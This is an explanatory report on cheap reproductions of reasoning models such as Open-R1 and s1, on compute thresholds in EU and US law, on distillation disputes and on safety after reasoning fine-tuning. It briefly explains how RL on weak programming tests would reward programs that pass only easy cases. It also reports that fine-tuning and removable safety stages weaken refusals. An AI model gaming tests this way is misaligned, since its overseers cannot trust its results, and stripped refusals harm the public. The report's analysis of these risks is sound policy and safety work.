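Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts. It also overtook DAPO's model, which was nearly 30% ahead with one attempt. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training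 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

With enough attempts, a model can hit some correct answers by luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. To check whether luck explained the base model's correct answers, the team read its reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, it had produced at least one valid solution to five of six. The programming results are also evidence against luck, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

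Making the first answer reliable is a real improvement even if the base model could already find the answer within 128 attempts, because those attempts are of little use to someone who cannot tell which one is right. Distillation did more in the same tests. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, which fits the results for s1.1.

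In a more extreme example, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., June 2025) found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Llama models did not benefit similarly. The random rewards seem to have amplified Qwen's existing tendency to work through problems in code. A higher score from a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the information in the reward.

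The best reply to Yue and colleagues is that the early runs were too short. In *ProRL* (May 2025), a team at Nvidia trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model beat its starting model across a wide range of k and solved some tasks on which the starting model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can give a model abilities its base model lacks, if the training follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result. Their finding probably describes the cheap mathematics runs of early 2025 well, but it is not a general limit on RL.

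### Open-R1: 800,000 traces from R1

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, started Open-R1 in late January 2025. Hugging Face divided the work into three steps:

1. Reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models by collecting reasoning traces from R1.
2. Reproduce R1-Zero's training with RL alone, which would probably need large new datasets.
3. Take a base model through several stages of training to a finished reasoning model, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

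Even running R1 was difficult. The model fits on 16 H100 chips, but that leaves only enough memory to answer eight questions at once. With 32 chips, Hugging Face could run 32 at once. R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens, and some exceeded 20,000.

For its first large dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, Hugging Face used R1 to generate two reasoning traces for each of 400,000 mathematics problems, running it on 512 H100s. Each chip produced about 15 traces an hour at first and 25 after a software change. At those rates, 800,000 traces would take between 32,000 and 53,000 GPU-hours. Hugging Face used its own chips, but at $3 per GPU-hour the work would have cost roughly $100,000 to $160,000, or 12 to 20 cents per trace. That estimate covers only generating the traces, and is between a third and a little over half of what DeepSeek spent on R1's reasoning training.

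A program then compared R1's answers with the known ones and found at least one correct answer for 55% of the problems. A second check, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, recovered 28,000 problems that the program had wrongly rejected, often because of how an answer was written. The final dataset has about 220,000 problems.

The filtering mattered less than one might expect. In a later experiment, Hugging Face fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200,000 unfiltered examples and on several filtered subsets. After 40 steps, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 61% on MATH-500, compared with 72% for the strictest filter, but the gap shrank as training went on. This may be because a model can learn useful habits from a trace that ends in a wrong answer, as Gandhi and colleagues' result suggests.

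### How close Open-R1 came to DeepSeek's models

In February, Hugging Face announced that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the new dataset matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. It made a similar announcement in May for a second model, trained on 350,000 traces in mathematics, programming and science. These are Hugging Face's own measurements:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
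|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B (February) | 36.7 | 40.0 | 90.6 | | |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B, same test | 43.3 | 40.0 | 91.6 | | |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B (May) | 52.7 | | 89.0 | 52.8 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B, same test | 51.3 | | 93.5 | 52.4 | 37.4 |

The February model tied DeepSeek's model on AIME 2025 and came close on MATH-500, but it solved two fewer problems on AIME 2024. "Matched" was therefore generous, although a gap of two problems could be chance. DeepSeek's model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 in the first comparison and 51.3% in the second, while DeepSeek had reported 55.5%. Hugging Face averaged 64 answers per problem in its later AIME tests, so the May figures are more reliable. They support the claim on three of the four benchmarks, but the Open-R1 model was 4.5 points behind on MATH-500.

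### Programs that passed the wrong tests

In March, Hugging Face released CodeForces-CoTs, a dataset of nearly 100,000 of R1's attempts at problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. These attempts were harder to check than mathematics answers because Codeforces displays only about the first 500 characters of a test case, so public datasets contain mainly the short, easy tests. Hugging Face submitted R1's programs for seven problems to the site after they had passed every public test, and all seven failed the full tests.

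This is a more serious problem for RL than for distillation. A student model can still learn from data that includes some bad examples, but RL would train a model to write programs that pass only easy tests, because those programs would earn the reward. Hugging Face therefore evaluated its models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students that publishes its full tests.

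Hugging Face fine-tuned two Qwen programming models on R1's traces and called them OlympicCoder. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the 32-billion-parameter version scored higher on the 2024 IOI problems than its teacher R1, which is about 20 times its size. This shows that a specialised student model can outperform a general teacher in the student's subject. No model that Hugging Face tested reached the score for a bronze medal, though o1 came close. The new reasoning behaviour was also narrow. When asked "What is 1+1?", a fine-tuned model answered in the style of the original Qwen model, without a reasoning trace, unless the researchers started the trace for it.

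### The unfinished steps

Hugging Face declared step 1 complete on 26 May 2025, in the last entry of the project's news log. It has not announced the completion of step 2 or step 3. The project appears to have stopped, although Hugging Face still describes the repository as a work in progress.

Open-R1 did release much of what step 2 needs. Its code can train a model with GRPO across many machines and safely run the programs the model writes in order to score them. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025) page also links to a collection named "Open R1-Zero Math". In March, the team wrote that the main pieces for steps 1 and 2 were in place and that it would next scale up GRPO to 32-billion-parameter models to produce its own versions of R1-Zero. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO had by then reached that size, which is about one-twentieth the size of R1-Zero.

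## What cheap reproduction meant for compute rules and safety

A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a model's developer has legal duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that such thresholds are the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look, because training compute correlates with capability and risk.

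### How far below the lines the projects fell

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to count operations. The first multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, so s1's 7 GPU-hours (25,200 seconds) come to at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the true figure is lower because chips never run at peak speed throughout.

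The second method estimates pretraining compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Qwen lists 32.5 billion parameters for the base model behind s1, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴.

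| | Operations | Share of the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| s1, final fine-tuning | at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00025% |
| R1, all reasoning training | about 5 × 10²³ | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pretraining | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Threshold in the 2023 US order | 10²⁶ | 1,000% |

s1's fine-tuning would have to be 400,000 times larger to reach the EU line by itself. That is no surprise, because it used about 140,000 times fewer operations than the pretraining it built on. R1 is the more awkward case for thresholds. Pretraining and reasoning training together come to less than 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a model about as good as o1 at mathematics was well below both lines.

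### The case against thresholds and chip controls

DeepSeek had turned ordinary models into reasoning models by training them on 800,000 examples. A week after R1 came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Import AI 397* that this made many ideas about controlling AI harder to carry out (Clark, 2025). He said a government would have to control any service that lets users see a strong model's reasoning traces, as well as chips and electricity. He thought R1 had made even that pointless, because anyone could now download it and use its reasoning traces to train other models.

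Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every rule for advanced AI assumed that capability came from ever larger pretraining runs. Those runs need so many chips and so much power that regulators could watch only a handful of companies. If reasoning training brought the gains instead, more companies could reach the frontier in more ways, and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations might miss them.

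Others questioned the US export controls, which since October 2022 have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding up the progress they were supposed to slow. Brookings acknowledged that this argument depended on DeepSeek's reported costs being accurate. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* also took R1 as a sign of how fast China could innovate around the restrictions.

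Clark's point is about copying an existing capability, while Brookings' is about creating a new one. The four small projects support only Clark's point. No plausible chip control would stop someone from using 16 H100s for 26 minutes, but that run produced a good model only because Alibaba and Google had already paid for much larger training runs.

### Efficiency helps the largest developers too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had worked out a reply before R1 existed. They write a model's performance as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). Here i is the money invested, fₕ converts money into operations (better chips raise it), and fₐ converts operations into performance (better algorithms raise it). When either improves, two things happen:

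- **Access effect.** A given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **Performance effect.** A given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

On this account, dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the largest developers' models and spread later. Oversight of those developers therefore still catches the worst risks early, though it does not prevent the spread, and the delay gives society time to prepare defences.

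Pilz and colleagues name two conditions that weaken this reply, and both applied in early 2025. One is a ceiling on performance: once a model solves nearly all of a contest's problems, a richer developer has little left to gain there, and followers catch up. The other is the release of model weights, which nobody can reverse and which lets others skip the investment. The $20 cost of s1 is mostly an example of the second condition.

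Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek what the headlines miss* applied the two effects to DeepSeek in January 2025. It added that chip controls take time to work. The first version, in 2022, left a loophole that let Nvidia sell the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, and the US closed it only in October 2023. Chinese companies were still running data centres they had filled with chips before then. Heim and Huang also expected the controls to most affect running models for large numbers of users, which takes 60% to 80% of a typical AI company's computing power, and to have less effect on any single training run.

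They also disputed that scarcity had made DeepSeek efficient. The company had owned a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips and reportedly had 50,000 H800s, and finding ways to save computation takes many experiments. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power to get the same result, and that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. His statement is better evidence than the Brookings account offers, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness. Scarcity may still have pushed his engineers to use less computation.

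In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 fit this trend. Companies use such savings to train better models for the same money. He thought R1 was cheap because reasoning training was new. Raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, so several companies could briefly make a good reasoning model if they started from a strong pretrained one. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as budgets grew to hundreds of millions of dollars.

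Amodei concluded that chip controls mattered more than before. He thought they could not keep tens of thousands of chips out of China, but might keep out the millions that the most powerful systems would need. His company competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from the policy, but people without that interest reached similar conclusions. Ball's *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025) argued that R1 did not invalidate the controls, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter ones. In April 2025, the US government stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip well suited to running models, and allowed them again that summer.

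### Longer reasoning as a way past a threshold

Test-time compute creates a different problem, because a law that counts training operations ignores it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the rule of thumb that increasing the computation used per answer by one power of ten is equivalent to increasing pretraining by about 0.7 powers of ten. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times as much computation per answer has an effective scale of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 powers of ten. That is close to the scale of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, but the law would treat it as a small model because it counts only the original 10²⁴.

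Ord noted that many methods stop improving long before a 10,000-fold increase in computation. In s1, for example, budget forcing brought no further improvement after the sixth "Wait". But he pointed out that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, so the limit depends on how well a developer has trained the model to use the extra time.

One remedy he considered is a second, lower threshold, for example 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to reason at length. By the figures above, this would cover R1. It would also cover s1, because training Qwen2.5-32B alone exceeded the threshold, so a student who spent $20 training such a model would have the duties of a frontier developer. The drawback of counting the computation used per answer is that the law would have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself.

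Reasoning training also makes total training compute a poorer guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimated that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as its pretraining, but that the amount used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Each operation of reasoning training seems to add more capability than one of pretraining. If that continues, a future model could stay under a compute threshold and still have abilities well beyond those the threshold was meant to cover.

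A LessWrong post, *DeepSeek lemon it's Wednesday*, defended compute thresholds by arguing that DeepSeek's methods would have produced better results with more compute. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to keep watching the largest developers. But it doesn't address models like R1, which was already strong despite falling below the threshold.

### How the law treats modified and distilled models

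President Trump revoked the US order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. That left the EU and individual US states as the main places with compute thresholds.

In July 2025, the European Commission said that anyone who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider under the AI Act if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For Qwen2.5-32B, the model s1 fine-tuned, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or some 47,000 times what s1's fine-tuning used. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed limit applies. For a model without systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10²³ operations, still more than 1,000 times what s1 used. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications met its test and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

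The guidelines treat the two sources of a distilled model's ability differently when they add up its operations for the systemic-risk line:

- The computation that trained the starting model counts, because its weights are part of the new model.
- The computation that trained the teacher does not count.
- The computation used to write the training examples counts if the examples are private, including those the developer threw away, but not if they are public.

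If the H100s ran at peak speed, generating Open-R1's 800,000 traces took between 1 and 2 × 10²³ operations, thousands of times as many as s1's fine-tuning. Since Hugging Face published the dataset, anyone who trains a model on it can leave those operations out of the model's official compute total. The Commission allows this because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. A student model can therefore gain much of an expensive teacher's skill while its official total hardly changes.

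The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission has said it will revise them as the technology changes.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. Counted this way, s1's total is about 3.5% of the threshold. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

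New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered a model made by distilling a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Even the June version would not have covered any of the four projects. None spent anything near $5 million, and neither did DeepSeek on R1's reasoning training.

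### Control over teachers

If the law does not count a teacher model's compute, the model's owner can still try to control who trains on its outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek denied doing so for R1's reasoning.

The dispute widened in February 2026, when Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

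A company can look for campaigns of that size, for example by spotting groups of accounts that send similar requests. Small campaigns are much harder to notice, and the s1 team's 59,029 answers from Gemini were less than 0.4% of the number Anthropic reported. Hiding the traces, as OpenAI did with o1, protects better against this kind of copying, but only while no comparable model shows its reasoning. That stopped being the case when R1 came out.

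It is also unclear how much protection would be good policy. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, wrote that letting developers learn from each other's models promotes competition and cheap innovation but reduces the reward for whoever paid for the original.

### Safety after reasoning fine-tuning

The four projects mainly published results on mathematics, programming, science and a number game. *s1*, for example, used three reasoning benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. This matters because Sky-T1 and s1 both started from an instruct model that Alibaba had trained to refuse some requests, and further training can make a model less likely to refuse them, even when the new examples are harmless.

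Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that DeepSeek's own distilled models were less safe than the instruct models they compared them with. They also found that the reasoning traces raised more safety concerns than the final answers, and that models with stronger reasoning could do more harm when they answered unsafe questions. The DeepSeek model used as the teacher also had safety problems. Amodei told ChinaTalk that it had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding information relevant to bioweapons, although he did not think it was dangerous yet.

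Making reasoning models safer can be cheap. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) tested 12 reasoning models and found that their safety had not kept up with their reasoning. It also introduced a training set in which a model reasons its way to a safe answer. Two models fine-tuned on this set became safer and kept their performance on six reasoning benchmarks. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2025) used only 1,000 training examples, the same number as s1. Fine-tuning on them raised safety scores by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered reasoning scores by an average of 1.1% across five.

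In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also restored a reasoning model's refusals with further training, but its reasoning got worse. The form of the training examples may explain part of the difference from *STAR-1*, whose examples work through the relevant safety rules first. Huang, Hu and colleagues' own dataset taught the model to refuse after very little thought, which could also discourage long reasoning on ordinary problems.

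A safety stage costs about as much as s1's training run, so a well-meaning team has little excuse for skipping it. But it doesn't stop someone who wants a model without refusals, because anyone who can download the weights can leave out the safety stage or undo it with further training. The risk of misuse therefore depends mostly on how capable the downloadable models are.

### How far open models are behind

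Estimates of that gap depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weights and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private figure is probably more accurate. The gap was smallest around the release of R1.

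*How far behind is open-source AI?*, which combines many tests into a single index, found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. R1 started from V3 and came out only a month later, so the two findings are compatible. They suggest that reasoning training closed much of the gap, as one would expect from Amodei's "crossover point".

His expectation that the moment would soon pass has held up less well. Epoch AI found that the best open-weights models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. One of these open models, GLM 5.3, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, according to an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection.

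The index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a slightly smaller gap of about two to three and a half months, now that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers release models close behind the frontier. The best open model it lists, GLM 5.2, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.
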